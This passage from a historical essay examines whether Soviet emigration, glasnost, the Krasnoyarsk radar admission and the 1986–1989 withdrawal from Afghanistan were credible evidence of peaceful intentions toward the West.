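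On 28 February Gorbachev announced that he was ready to sign a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, without conditions on SDI. This removed the obstacle that had prevented a missile agreement at Reykjavik and made the treaty of December 1987 possible.

The main reason to think Sakharov influenced the decision is its timing, which is weak evidence. Gorbachev had already suggested a separate agreement on the missiles in Europe in Paris in October 1985, before he tied them to SDI again at Reykjavik. Soviet scientists close to the government had argued for years that the Soviet Union could counter SDI cheaply. On 25 February 1987 Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a memorandum, based partly on talks with visiting American politicians, that recommended untying the package, and the Politburo took up the question the next day. Gorbachev also accepted only part of Sakharov's proposal.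 He kept the SDI condition for long-range strategic missiles, and the Soviet government did not drop it until September 1989.

Sakharov's public arguments for the change probably made it easier to defend, but Gorbachev could well have made it without him. The leadership may also have hoped to benefit from his presence at the forum. Vladimir Bukovsky, a former political prisoner who copied many of the party's secret files, quotes Bukovsky Archive material in which officials noted with approval that Sakharov had criticised SDI while in Gorky. Even so, Sakharov had told a Moscow audience that the Soviet negotiating position was mistaken, and he remained free to say so again.

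### How many people left

Emigration is easier to measure than the release of prisoners, because organisations abroad counted the arrivals. The Jewish figures below come from the National Conference on Soviet Jewry. JTA reported those for 1985 and 1986, and its *Soviet Emigration Tops 71000 for 1989 as More Go to Israel* (1990) gives those for later years. The German figures are the West German government's count of ethnic Germans arriving from the Soviet Union.

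| Year | Jews | Ethnic Germans |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,140 | 460 |
| 1986 | 914 | 753 |
| 1987 | 8,155 | 14,488 |
| 1988 | 18,965 | 47,572 |
| 1989 | 71,196 | 98,134 |

A second organisation, the Intergovernmental Committee for Migration in Geneva, reported similar totals for Jewish emigration. It counted 8,011 departures in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Jewish 1987 Emigration Totals 8,011, Largest Since 1981* (1988). In 1988 it counted an average of 1,673 a month, or about 20,000 for the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

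More Armenians (5,305) than Jews (4,672) left the Soviet Union in the first five months of 1988, according to JTA's *Soviet Emigration Highest Since April 81*.

Some recent scholarship puts the number of exit visas issued to Soviet Jews in 1988 at 80,000, about four times the number of Jews who left. That figure is almost certainly the total for all emigrant groups. If Armenians continued to leave at the same rate, nearly 13,000 would have left by the end of the year, bringing the total for Armenians, Jews and Germans to roughly 79,000. Jewish emigration therefore grew about twentyfold between 1986 and 1988, rather than eightyfold.

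Jewish emigration had previously peaked in 1979, the year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, so high emigration did not by itself prove that Soviet aims were peaceful. JTA's *8000 Plus Soviet Jews Emigrated in 1987 but Activists Discontented* reports that activists were also unimpressed by the 1987 total, which they compared with the 400,000 Jews they believed wanted to leave.

The pattern of emigration in the late 1980s was more reassuring than the number of Jewish emigrants alone. Jewish emigration had powerful supporters in Congress, but the Los Angeles Times article *Suddenly, the Soviets Open the Door* (1989) called the departure of ethnic Germans "largely unnoticed". If the Soviet government had wanted only to please Washington, it would have had little need to let so many Germans and Armenians leave. It did have other reasons to oblige West Germany, an important source of trade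 and credit.

Moscow also began to clear the backlog of refuseniks, people it had refused permission to emigrate. The National Conference knew of 11,000 at the start of 1987 and 2,696 at the end of 1988. During 1989, getting into the United States became the main difficulty for many emigrants, and that October the United States tightened its refugee policy.

### Lists of names

Much of the American effort consisted of giving Soviet officials lists of people. A briefing book in the Reagan Library has a "representation list" of separated spouses, other divided families and dual US-Soviet nationals. Other lists named political prisoners and refuseniks. Reagan and Shultz raised these names with Gorbachev and Shevardnadze, and their staff went through the details with Soviet officials. Reagan preferred to raise cases privately and not claim victory when somebody was freed, so that Soviet leaders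 could give way without embarrassment.

Shevardnadze's replies to an American list of cases in September 1988 show how the method worked. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he reported favourable decisions in eleven cases: six refuseniks, three pardoned prisoners, one prisoner whose sentence had been halved, and one patient whom doctors would release from a psychiatric hospital. Officials were still considering whether to end two people's exile. Three other cases remained unsettled because of state secrets, and one person on the list had never applied to leave.

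The Soviet government could quickly free people named on lists without changing the system that had trapped them. American officials knew this, and in an earlier State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* they asked for both a solution to the immediate cases and a long-term remedy. Schifter's *Our Approach to the Soviet Union Concerning Human Rights* turned this distinction into a plan. Schifter wanted humanitarian releases first, because they required no significant change in the Soviet system, then a somewhat more open society, and eventually full compliance with the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 agreement in which European and North American states had accepted human rights commitments.

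Regular talks on human rights began with Shultz's visit to Moscow in April 1987. Until then, Soviet officials had usually answered complaints about human rights by calling the subject a domestic matter. The Wende Museum's *The Emigration Process from 1987 to 1989* describes how the two foreign ministries set up groups under their deputy ministers to work on humanitarian cases. During his April visit, Shultz also attended a Passover meal for refuseniks at the American ambassador's house.

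Schifter's main partner in these talks was Anatoly Adamishin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister who wanted reform. The two men later wrote a history of the negotiations, in which Adamishin described the foreign ministry's struggles with the KGB and the interior ministry. American requests gave him an argument to use against those ministries at home. The talks gradually moved from individual cases to general rules. In February 1988 Shultz heard in Moscow that the government would stop requiring emigrants to have a close relative abroad, according to JTA's *Shultz Stresses Human Rights with Refuseniks Shevardnadze*. In early 1989 American psychiatrists went to the Soviet Union and examined people the authorities had confined in mental hospitals, apparently for political reasons.

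Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought these changes did more than anything else to convince Shultz that he and Shevardnadze had compatible goals. In Matlock's account, Shevardnadze had always been more courteous about human rights than his predecessor, but in 1987 he went beyond arranging occasional visas and began trying to change the system.

Progress was uneven and often depended on the timing of diplomatic meetings. Several well-known refuseniks received their visas before Shevardnadze met Shultz in September 1987, according to JTA's *Talks and Emigration* (1987). Releases just before a meeting looked like concessions made to create a good atmosphere. After the Washington summit that December, Schifter told reporters that what mattered was "what happens in between meetings", according to JTA's *At the Summit Much Talk but Little Progress on Human Rights*.

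In November 1987, Schifter's delegation returned from Moscow convinced that the Soviet leadership had hardened its position on prisoners, emigration and the right to demonstrate. American officials had expected a large release for the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November, but it did not happen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Toughens Stand on Human Rights, U.S. Official Says*. Reagan still signed the missile treaty a few weeks later, so he evidently did not require steady improvement in human rights.

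In a 1988 speech text held by the Reagan Library, he welcomed the release of Sakharov and other prisoners, greater emigration and greater tolerance of dissent as "new and good", but said the basic structure of the system had not changed.

### The Vienna bargain, 1986 to 1989

In Vienna the United States and its allies made linkage a formal condition of arms talks. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the group of 35 states that had signed the Helsinki Final Act, opened a review meeting there on 4 November 1986. The meeting covered security and human rights, and it could adopt a final document only if every member agreed.

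The Soviet government wanted the meeting to lead to new talks on conventional forces in Europe, which would replace a negotiation that had produced nothing since 1973. It also wanted to hold a human rights conference in Moscow, which Shevardnadze proposed in his opening speech. Many Western delegates found this proposal absurd while Sakharov was still in Gorky.

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began working out the terms of the conventional talks in Vienna in February 1987. But Western governments refused to let those talks start until the full conference had agreed on new written human rights guarantees, as JTA's *Shultz Reports New Progress in Soviet Human Rights Record* explains. They also looked at Moscow's actions. Shultz, who said that "deeds are more important than words", judged the Soviet record by emigration, prisoners and divided families.

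NATO also wanted the talks, as a way to reduce the Soviet lead in conventional forces, but it could wait, and did for more than two years. As a further concession, the West could offer to accept the Moscow conference. At the end of November 1988 Shultz said the United States would agree to attend only if the Soviet Union was "basically complying" with the Helsinki commitments. A week later Gorbachev promised the United Nations broad changes in Soviet human rights policy, including easier rules for would-be emigrants who had known state secrets. Moscow also stopped jamming foreign radio stations that winter. Reagan accepted the Moscow conference in early January 1989.

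The final document, completed that month, confirmed everyone's right to leave their country and return to it. Governments were to decide most applications to rejoin family abroad within three months. Any member state could raise an individual case with another and was entitled to an answer, so the practice of passing lists became part of an agreement among 35 governments. The talks on conventional forces opened in Vienna on 9 March.

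The bargain freed prisoners and let people emigrate, but it also made these concessions harder to interpret, because Moscow was getting talks it wanted in return. Emigration after January 1989 is therefore better evidence. By then Moscow had obtained the talks and the promise of a conference and could have reduced emigration again, but nearly four times as many Jews left in 1989 as in 1988. The Soviet government still had something to gain by letting them go, since the conference was not due until 1991 and the Jackson-Vanik amendment continued to deny it normal trade terms.

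## 1986 to 1989: press freedom and political reform

Most Soviet citizens had never gone to prison for their opinions and did not want to emigrate, so the main change for them under Gorbachev was in what they could read, hear and say. He called this policy glasnost, usually translated as openness, and called his reform of the economy and later of political institutions perestroika, or restructuring. Sakharov had argued that disarmament was inconceivable without an open society. If he was right, these reforms should have made Soviet arms offers easier to believe.

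### Chernobyl

In the spring of 1986 Soviet leaders still hid disasters when they could. On 26 April a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine, and the government announced nothing for two days. Foreign governments got their first sign of the accident from radioactive contamination in Sweden, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*, a collection of declassified documents. On 28 April the Politburo agreed to publish an announcement, and the news agency TASS released a few lines that evening. Two days later the foreign ministry closed Kyiv to diplomats and foreign journalists. Dispatches kept by the Bulgarian news agency BTA record that the White House called on Moscow to meet its international obligations and tell other countries what had happened.

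Four months later Soviet scientists gave a much fuller account at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting on the accident, held in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, opened the meeting with a five-hour presentation. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Western specialists praised its candour and detail. Time's *Soviet Union We Are Still Not Satisfied* described more doubt and mistrust among the delegates.

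Legasov put most of the blame on the reactor's staff, who had broken the operating rules. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an IAEA advisory group based its report on his account. But the National Security Archive documents show that by July the Politburo knew the reactor's design was also at fault. That month it spoke publicly of gross negligence and announced the dismissal of four officials. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist who later obtained the Politburo's papers, wrote in an analysis reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992) that its members had "invented different categories of truth" for the East, the West, the IAEA and their own citizens.

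A Western expert in Vienna could see that the Soviet government had become more open but could not tell how much it was still hiding, and arms negotiators faced the same problem.

### The press and foreign radio

In 1986 the leadership approved the release of *Repentance*, a film by the Georgian director Tengiz Abuladze. In it, a victim's daughter keeps digging up the corpse of a small-town dictator who resembles Stalin. That year Alexander Yakovlev, who oversaw propaganda for the Communist Party, helped install new editors at two publications. Vitaly Korotich turned Ogonyok, a tame illustrated weekly, into a magazine that investigated Stalin's crimes and official corruption. Yegor Yakovlev, who was no relation, took over Moscow News, a propaganda paper for foreigners, and made it one of the boldest newspapers in the country. In March 1987 the paper reprinted an open letter in which Vladimir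 Bukovsky and other émigrés doubted that glasnost was genuine.

The press was freer, but the party had given these editors their jobs and could take them away, so their freedom still depended on who was winning in the Politburo. In March 1988 the newspaper Sovetskaya Rossiya printed a long letter from Nina Andreyeva, a chemistry teacher in Leningrad, who defended Stalin and attacked the reforms. Many editors took it for a change in the official line, and hardly any criticised it until Pravda, the party's main newspaper, published a reply three weeks later.

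Soviet editors had no control over foreign radio stations, so the government had spent heavily for decades on jamming them. *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (September 1986) described a system of 13 long-range and 81 local centres, with a total power of about 40,000 kilowatts. It covered areas where 100 to 130 million people lived, but worked poorly more than 30 kilometres outside the cities.

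The two men, who also signed the secret paper on Sakharov's return, recommended that the government stop jamming the BBC, the Voice of America and two Asian stations. They wanted to use the spare equipment for "higher-quality and reliable jamming" of Radio Liberty, Radio Free Europe and the West German and Israeli stations. The US-funded Radio Liberty broadcast news about the Soviet Union itself, so it competed most directly with the Soviet press.

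The government largely followed their advice. It stopped jamming the BBC in January 1987 and the Voice of America in May, and a foreign ministry spokesman attributed the second decision to glasnost. But each time it used the transmitters to jam other stations instead, as the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* pointed out at the time.

| Station | Earlier pauses in jamming | Jamming finally ended |
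|---|---|---|
| BBC | 1963–68 and 1973–80 | January 1987 |
| Voice of America | 1963–68 and 1973–80 | May 1987 |
| Radio Liberty | None since it began broadcasting in 1953 | November 1988 |

Western governments had good reason not to read much into the decisions of 1987. Moscow had stopped jamming the BBC and the Voice of America before, when relations were good, but resumed when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and again during the unrest in Poland in 1980 (dates from the Cold War Radio Museum). JTA's *USSR Ends Jamming of VOA, BBC, DW but Still Jams Radio Israel* reported that observers saw the 1973 pause as an attempt to appease American senators who had criticised the Soviet system.

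The Soviet Union had always jammed Radio Liberty until late 1988. It stopped without any announcement on the night of 29 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surprise Action Seen as Good-Will Gesture*, although Parta (2007) dates the change a week earlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Glasnost Came to the Soviet Airwaves* estimates that more than 22 million regular listeners across the Soviet Union could now hear the station clearly.

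Gorbachev had several reasons to stop jamming the station that had little to do with peaceful aims. He was about to meet Reagan and President-elect George Bush, and he still wanted the human rights conference in Moscow. British experts put the cost of jamming at $1.2 billion a year, and Soviet officials had told Malcolm Forbes Jr., the chairman of the American board that ran the station, that it made them look foolish. Still, ending it would have hurt a government that meant to lie to its citizens about a foreign war more than one that did not, so it was better evidence than the earlier decisions on the BBC and the Voice of America.

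### The party conference and the elections

In 1988 Gorbachev moved from permitting criticism to changing how the country chose its officials. On 27 May the newspapers published the "theses" of the party's Central Committee, a set of proposals for a national party conference the following month. The proposals included contested elections, limits on terms of office, independent courts and the presumption of innocence.

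The 19th Party Conference met in Moscow from 28 June to 1 July. Television viewers saw delegates argue, and one named senior leaders he thought should retire. The conference spent little time on foreign policy. It endorsed a new national parliament, the Congress of People's Deputies, which voters would partly elect. In September Gorbachev removed or demoted several senior party conservatives, including Ligachev and Chebrikov.

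The elections took place on 26 March 1989. Of the 2,250 seats, 750 belonged to the Communist Party, the trade unions and other official organisations, which chose their own deputies. Voters filled the rest, though about a quarter of the districts had only one candidate. Boris Yeltsin, whom Gorbachev had dismissed as party chief in Moscow, won nearly 90 per cent of the vote there. The party chief of the Leningrad region stood unopposed and still lost, because most voters crossed out his name. Sakharov entered the Congress through a seat reserved for the Academy of Sciences.

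The Soviet Union was still far from democratic. Nearly nine in ten of the new deputies were Communist Party members, and the constitution guaranteed the party's leading role until March 1990. No law protected the press until that summer. Censors kept a list of forbidden subjects, much of it about military matters. In April 1989 soldiers broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, and about 20 people died.

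### What openness revealed about Soviet weapons

Sakharov argued for openness partly on the grounds that weapons are hard to hide in a society where people can ask questions. Political reform also makes a promise harder for a later leader to break, since that leader would have to overcome more people. The Soviet record supports Sakharov's argument less than one might expect.

The best test is a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. It allowed each country to build large early-warning radars only along its borders and facing outwards, so that they could not direct a defence of the interior. The Krasnoyarsk station stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. An American satellite found it in 1983. For the next six years Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking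 objects in space.

Soviet officials privately knew that the radar station violated the ABM Treaty. On 24 December 1986, the day after Sakharov's train reached Moscow, the Soviet arms control official Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note, now held by George Washington University, that the station "indeed contradicts" the treaty. In August 1988 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov told his American counterpart over lunch that the radar was in the wrong place, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. A week later, talks between the two governments in Geneva ended with the Soviet delegation refusing to dismantle the station and the United States declaring new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until it was gone, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported.

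Moscow stopped construction that October and offered to turn the station into a space research centre. In September 1989 Shevardnadze told James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, that the Soviet Union would dismantle it completely. On 23 October he admitted to the Supreme Soviet, the smaller chamber elected by the Congress from its members, that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he implied the military had misled the country's civilian leaders, who had needed time to learn the truth. This is hard to accept in full, because Katayev's note shows that at least one official had put the truth in writing almost three years earlier. However, the note does not show which leaders had read it.

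A satellite, not glasnost, exposed the radar, and American pressure had much to do with the decision to demolish it. Glasnost added the public confession, which a Soviet minister would hardly have made to the obedient parliament of 1985. The confession impressed Washington. A senior State Department official told the Los Angeles Times that the "straighter" Moscow could be on such matters, the greater American confidence would be. The confession also suited Soviet policy. Reagan's officials had cited the radar as a reason to build missile defences, and The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that Shevardnadze had no doubt meant to take that argument away.

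In May 1989 the new parliament brought out one important military secret when Gorbachev told it that annual defence spending was 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the official figure, although Western analysts thought even that too low. But the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated another treaty of 1972, continued throughout glasnost. Western governments learned its scale only after one of its scientists defected to Britain in October 1989, the month of Shevardnadze's confession. Anyone who relied on the Moscow newspapers that autumn would have badly underestimated what the state still concealed, so Western governments continued to need satellites, defectors and inspectors.

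The argument that reform makes a reversal harder has better support. Shevardnadze (1989), in *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, told the deputies that the foreign response to Soviet policy depended on "the consistency and irreversibility of perestroika". He argued that two earlier thaws had failed because society as a whole had not been ready for them, and claimed that he could now guarantee that the reforms were irreversible.

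Shevardnadze had been too confident about the reforms. In December 1990 he resigned, warning that a dictatorship was coming, and in August 1991 a group of officials that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB sent tanks into Moscow and closed most of the newspapers. Their coup collapsed within three days. Yeltsin, by then the elected president of Russia, led the resistance, and journalists from the banned newspapers kept publishing. The reforms had not prevented an attempt to reverse them, but they had given its opponents the authority and the means to defeat it.

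### How Western leaders read the reforms

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was among the first to treat glasnost as important evidence. After visiting Moscow in the spring of 1987, she wrote to Reagan that she was "firmly convinced" the West should encourage Gorbachev, especially in his efforts to create "a much more open society". When he stopped in Britain that December on his way to sign the missile treaty in Washington, journalists noticed that she emphasized his reforms almost as much as the arms talks. She thought the determination behind the reforms also promised progress in the negotiations. Though her opinion of Gorbachev had improved, she still did not accept his plan to abolish nuclear weapons, and she had defended nuclear deterrence on Soviet television during her Moscow visit.

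Reagan was more doubtful in public. In West Berlin on 12 June 1987, he noted that Moscow had released some political prisoners, stopped jamming certain foreign broadcasts and given some enterprises more freedom. He asked whether these changes were profound or only "token gestures", meant to mislead Western opinion or to strengthen the Soviet system without changing it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Mr. Gorbachev, Open This Gate, Tear Down This Wall’*, he then named a non-military sign that he would consider "unmistakable", asking Gorbachev to come to the Brandenburg Gate, open it and tear down the Berlin Wall. His caution about the broadcasts was reasonable, because the Soviets had stopped jamming the Voice of America less than a month earlier and were jamming Radio Liberty more than before.

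Some sceptics accepted that the reforms were real and feared them for that reason. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, argued in a memorandum for Reagan in November 1987 that Soviet leaders wanted to modernise their economy mainly to strengthen the state and consolidate its power abroad. He had some support from Russian history, since Peter the Great had brought in Western methods largely to win wars. The argument is a strong objection to treating economic reform as evidence of good faith, as Schifter had also seen, but it is weaker against the political reforms of 1988 and 1989. Gorbachev may have hoped that contested elections would help him against conservative officials, but a ruler preparing for a long struggle with the West would seldom allow elections in which voters could reject senior party officials, as they rejected the party chief in Leningrad.

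Jack Matlock, who had become the American ambassador in Moscow in 1987, saw the difference as soon as he read the theses of May 1988. He was "electrified", and the next day he told Reagan, who was on his way to a summit in Moscow, that the Soviet Union would "never be the same". The party had decided a year earlier to hold the conference, which makes it less likely that the theses were published just to impress Reagan. Douglas MacEachin, who ran Soviet analysis at the CIA, later placed the turning point in the last months of 1988. He thought that until September sceptics could still argue that the country would drift back to Brezhnev's system, but that by the end of the year nobody could plausibly call the reforms mere talk. Both men were judging whether the changes at home were real and lasting, which did not settle what Moscow would do with its army.

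In 1988 Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that Gorbachev, glasnost and perestroika had "undeniably improved the overall climate" for relations between the superpowers. That is a much weaker claim than saying Soviet promises about weapons could now be believed. The historian Mark Kramer, in *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev*, credits other decisions with winning over American sceptics. In his account, their numbers fell when Gorbachev began to make dramatic concessions in the arms talks and then decided to withdraw Soviet troops from Afghanistan.

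## 1986 to 1989: the withdrawal from Afghanistan

Kramer credits the withdrawal from Afghanistan with helping to win over American sceptics. It took Gorbachev nearly four years, and his first public move towards it was largely fake. On 25 February 1986 he told a Communist Party congress that "counter-revolution and imperialism" had turned Afghanistan into a "bleeding wound", and that he would like to bring Soviet troops home soon. He gave no date and blamed the war on the other side, so the speech committed him to very little.

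### The six regiments of 1986

On 28 July 1986, Gorbachev announced in Vladivostok that six regiments would leave Afghanistan by the end of the year. They had nearly 6,000 of the about 115,000 Soviet soldiers in the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Plan Cutbacks in Afghanistan*. In return, he wanted the United States and others to cut their military aid to the mujahideen, the guerrillas fighting the Soviet army and the communist government in Kabul. He said anyone interested could easily confirm the withdrawal. A State Department spokesman replied that earlier withdrawals had been routine rotations, which left the total unchanged.

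American intelligence agencies did check, and concluded that the departing units were either of little use in that war or had only just arrived.

| Units | Soldiers in each regiment | Why their departure made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two motorised rifle regiments | About 2,000 | They had entered Afghanistan after Gorbachev's speech |
| One tank regiment | About 1,000 | Tanks had limited value in the mountains, and some of these had also just arrived |
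| Three anti-aircraft regiments | About 300 | The guerrillas had no aircraft |

Only the rifle regiments mattered much against small bands of guerrillas, and the Soviet army kept all 12 it already had in Afghanistan by bringing in new units to withdraw instead. The CIA's *Developments in Afghanistan* (1986) reports that equipment for the deception began crossing the border on 29 July, the day after the speech. By mid-October the army had the main elements of two new rifle regiments and two tank battalions ready to leave again in front of journalists.

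Leonard Peroots, the general who ran the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, called the withdrawal "a sham and a deception". He put the real reduction at 2,000 men, from 118,000 to 116,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Intelligence Chief Calls Soviet Troop Pullout From Afghanistan a Sham*. He also said that in seven years of war no Soviet air defence unit had fired a shot in combat.

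Many observers were unimpressed even without satellite photographs. At one ceremony, a Russian-speaking reporter found that the soldiers had rehearsed their answers and kept glancing at their officers for help. The Chinese party newspaper, Renmin Ribao, pointed out that Moscow had published no timetable for withdrawing the rest of its army. An expansionist government would give up surplus anti-aircraft guns as readily as a peaceful one, so the withdrawal would have been poor evidence of peaceful intentions even if every regiment had been genuine.

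The deception also made later promises harder to believe. The CIA expected Pakistan, which supplied the guerrillas with American weapons, to become more suspicious of Soviet pledges. It thought the Pakistanis might insist on strong monitoring and would be less willing to accept a slow withdrawal.

### A decision that outsiders could not see

Gorbachev had already decided to leave. *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009) traces the decision in principle to a Politburo meeting on 17 October 1985. In his memoirs, excerpted by the National Security Archive (2019), Dobrynin recalled Gorbachev telling his colleagues that nobody quite knew what Soviet soldiers were doing in Afghanistan and that it was time to go. The others agreed in reluctant silence. Many of them had approved the invasion, so Gorbachev did not call it a blunder. He also set no date for the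 withdrawal.

In June 1986 Gorbachev proposed withdrawing some troops early to draw the United States and Pakistan into serious talks. It is unclear whether he knew that the army would send in new regiments just to withdraw them. American analysts were right that the withdrawal was fake, but the Soviet government did intend to leave Afghanistan.

Gorbachev later gave two reasons for the delay. Soviet leaders feared that the world would see a withdrawal as a humiliating retreat, and they kept trying to leave a stable and friendly government behind. In May 1986 they replaced the Afghan leader, Babrak Karmal, with Najibullah, a former head of the secret police, who announced a policy of "national reconciliation" with the guerrillas. The policy made little progress. That November Gorbachev warned the Politburo that without a new approach the army would be fighting for another 20 or 30 years,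 according to a transcript quoted by the Combat Studies Institute, a US Army research centre.

Western governments had only Soviet statements and hints to go on. By the spring of 1987 Moscow had reduced its proposed withdrawal period from four years to 18 months, and Soviet officials were saying privately that the invasion had been a mistake. *USSR-Afghanistan* (1987), a CIA memorandum of 10 April, described these moves as probably "increasingly sophisticated ploys" to keep a client government in Kabul. The analysts took the hints seriously enough to review them at length but judged it "highly unlikely" that Moscow had decided to withdraw soon and accept whatever followed.

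The analysts doubted it because Moscow had never let a country that had started on the path to socialism under its guidance turn back. If the Soviets were serious, the analysts would expect them to discuss a compromise in formal, high-level meetings as well as in private conversations, and to propose a withdrawal lasting less than a year. Moscow had done both within a year of the memorandum.

In September 1987 Shevardnadze privately told Shultz that Soviet troops would leave, and Shultz believed him. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to the trust the two men had built. Shevardnadze gave up nothing by making the promise, but Shultz would soon know whether he had kept it, and a lie would have damaged every later conversation between them. Other American officials lacked this relationship with Shevardnadze and gave his assurance much less weight.

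Robert Gates of the CIA was one of the doubters. On New Year's Eve 1987 he bet a State Department diplomat that Gorbachev would not announce a withdrawal before Reagan left office in January 1989. He lost the bet in less than six weeks. In his memoirs Gates admitted that he had made "an intelligence forecast based on fortune cookie wisdom", because he had relied on a Chinese saying that the bear never spits out what it has eaten.

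### The date and the Geneva Accords

After the Washington summit of December 1987, Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told reporters that the important thing was a firm commitment to a short timetable rather than "the profession of intentions" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets’ Afghan Withdrawal a Step Closer, U.S. Official Declares*). He also wanted to know the order in which the troops would leave. If the units that did most of the fighting stayed until last, Moscow could stop halfway and keep most of its fighting strength.

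Gorbachev met most of these demands on 8 February 1988. He announced publicly that the withdrawal would start on 15 May if Pakistan and the Afghan government reached a settlement by 15 March in the UN-run talks in Geneva. In a message to the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, Reagan acknowledged that the Soviets had shown they were serious. They had set a starting date, shortened the timetable, accepted monitoring and agreed to take many of the troops out early. Shultz noticed that Gorbachev's statement described regional conflicts in general as "bleeding wounds", according to a State Department record of his talks with Shevardnadze.

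The main remaining dispute was over weapons. Under a formula dating from 1985, the United States and Pakistan would stop arming the guerrillas once the Soviet withdrawal began, but Moscow could go on arming Najibullah. The Wilson Center's *Conversation between M.S. Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan on Afghanistan (Excerpt)* (1987) records that Gorbachev asked Reagan for this American cut-off at the December summit. Early in 1988 Shultz insisted instead on "symmetry", meaning that either both governments would stop supplying weapons or both could continue. The Los Angeles Times' *Shultz, Shevardnadze Confer on Summit* reports that an American official called the old formula unfair and said it would cause serious political problems at home.

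Symmetry was a reasonable demand, but it changed the terms after Moscow had set a date. Shevardnadze suspected that Washington had accepted the old formula only because it never expected Soviet troops to leave. Gorbachev accused Shultz of rejecting his own government's advice. In March, after a long argument in Washington, Shevardnadze told Shultz that he had believed him until that afternoon and his confidence was shaken. His deputy, Adamishin, said during the talks that Moscow might have to reverse the withdrawal, then took the remark back, calling it "emotional".

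Shevardnadze eventually proposed leaving arms supplies out of the agreement, which let the United States and the Soviet Union sign without either giving way. Pakistan and Afghanistan signed the Geneva Accords on 14 April, promising not to interfere in each other's affairs, and the two superpowers signed as guarantors. Soviet forces would start leaving on 15 May, half would be out by 15 August, and the rest by 15 February 1989. The settlement came a month after the deadline in Gorbachev's offer, but he kept to his original starting date.

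Shultz said after the signing that the United States would "meet restraint with restraint" if Moscow stopped arming Kabul. Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, complained to Shultz the next day that nobody had cleared this wording. Powell wrote that Reagan expected to supply the mujahideen according to their needs, whatever the Soviets did. Weapons kept flowing to both sides, and Pakistan went on passing them to the guerrillas despite its promise not to interfere.

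The Soviet withdrawal was stronger evidence that Moscow was not expansionist because the United States refused to stop arming the guerrillas. If Washington had cut them off, Moscow could have left without much risk to its client Najibullah, and an expansionist government might have gladly accepted that bargain. Gorbachev instead withdrew his army while the guerrillas were still receiving weapons.

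### Nine months of withdrawal

US intelligence agencies had changed their view of Soviet plans before the withdrawal began. Their special estimate of March 1988, the CIA's *USSR* (1988), concluded that Moscow had made "a firm decision" to leave and would start that year even if the Geneva talks were deadlocked. The agencies put the chance of a delay or reversal at perhaps less than one in five. In public, Shevardnadze still avoided promising a withdrawal without an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shevardnadze Hedges on Afghan Withdrawal*.

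In the same estimate, the agencies saw very little chance that Najibullah's government would last long after Soviet troops left, and thought it might fall before they had all gone. They believed that Soviet leaders also rated its chances as poor. Robert Peck of the State Department told Congress that the Afghan government's early demise was "inevitable" once the troops had gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Fall of Afghan Regime as Soviets Leave*.

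About half of the roughly 115,000 troops left by mid-August, as Moscow had promised. Najibullah's army then suffered a series of defeats. Soviet troops went back into action to stop the guerrillas from capturing important towns, and in late October Moscow sent in advanced aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, according to a briefing paper in the Reagan Library. Moscow also said it would suspend the start of the final phase of the withdrawal. For several weeks, Western governments had reason to wonder whether the sceptics had been right.

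Najibullah was still begging for help in January 1989. Shevardnadze, who had given Shultz the first private assurance, now wanted to slow the withdrawal or leave some forces behind to protect the Afghan government. The military leadership argued for a complete withdrawal and won. On 15 February, the last day the accords allowed, General Boris Gromov crossed the bridge at Termez into Soviet territory, ending the occupation.

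Najibullah stayed in power longer than nearly everyone had expected. After the withdrawal Moscow sent him aid reportedly worth $300 million a month, much more than the guerrillas were receiving, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *Lessons of the Soviet Withdrawal from Afghanistan*. American analysts reversed their forecast, and a later CIA estimate, *Afghanistan*, judged that the Kabul government would probably last at least another 12 months. He held on until April 1992, nearly four months after Gorbachev lost power.

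### What Shultz and Weinberger concluded

Shultz thought the withdrawal mattered far beyond Afghanistan because it would break a principle of "never letting go" that he and his colleagues believed Soviet leaders followed. Under this principle, Moscow would not allow a communist government to fall. Its best-known version was the Brezhnev Doctrine, the 1968 Soviet claim to a right to intervene where communist rule in an allied country was threatened. Reagan was more restrained at the Moscow summit, telling Gorbachev that the withdrawal was "a tangible step in the right direction".

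Shultz's reasoning was sound but incomplete. A government that intended to keep every communist ally in power by force would have been very reluctant to let the others see it leave one that it expected to collapse. The March 1988 estimate predicted that the withdrawal would make other Soviet clients doubt Moscow's resolve. But Afghanistan was not a member of the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet leaders had much more at stake in Poland or East Germany. They might have given up a poor country on their southern border and still fought for the states between them and NATO.

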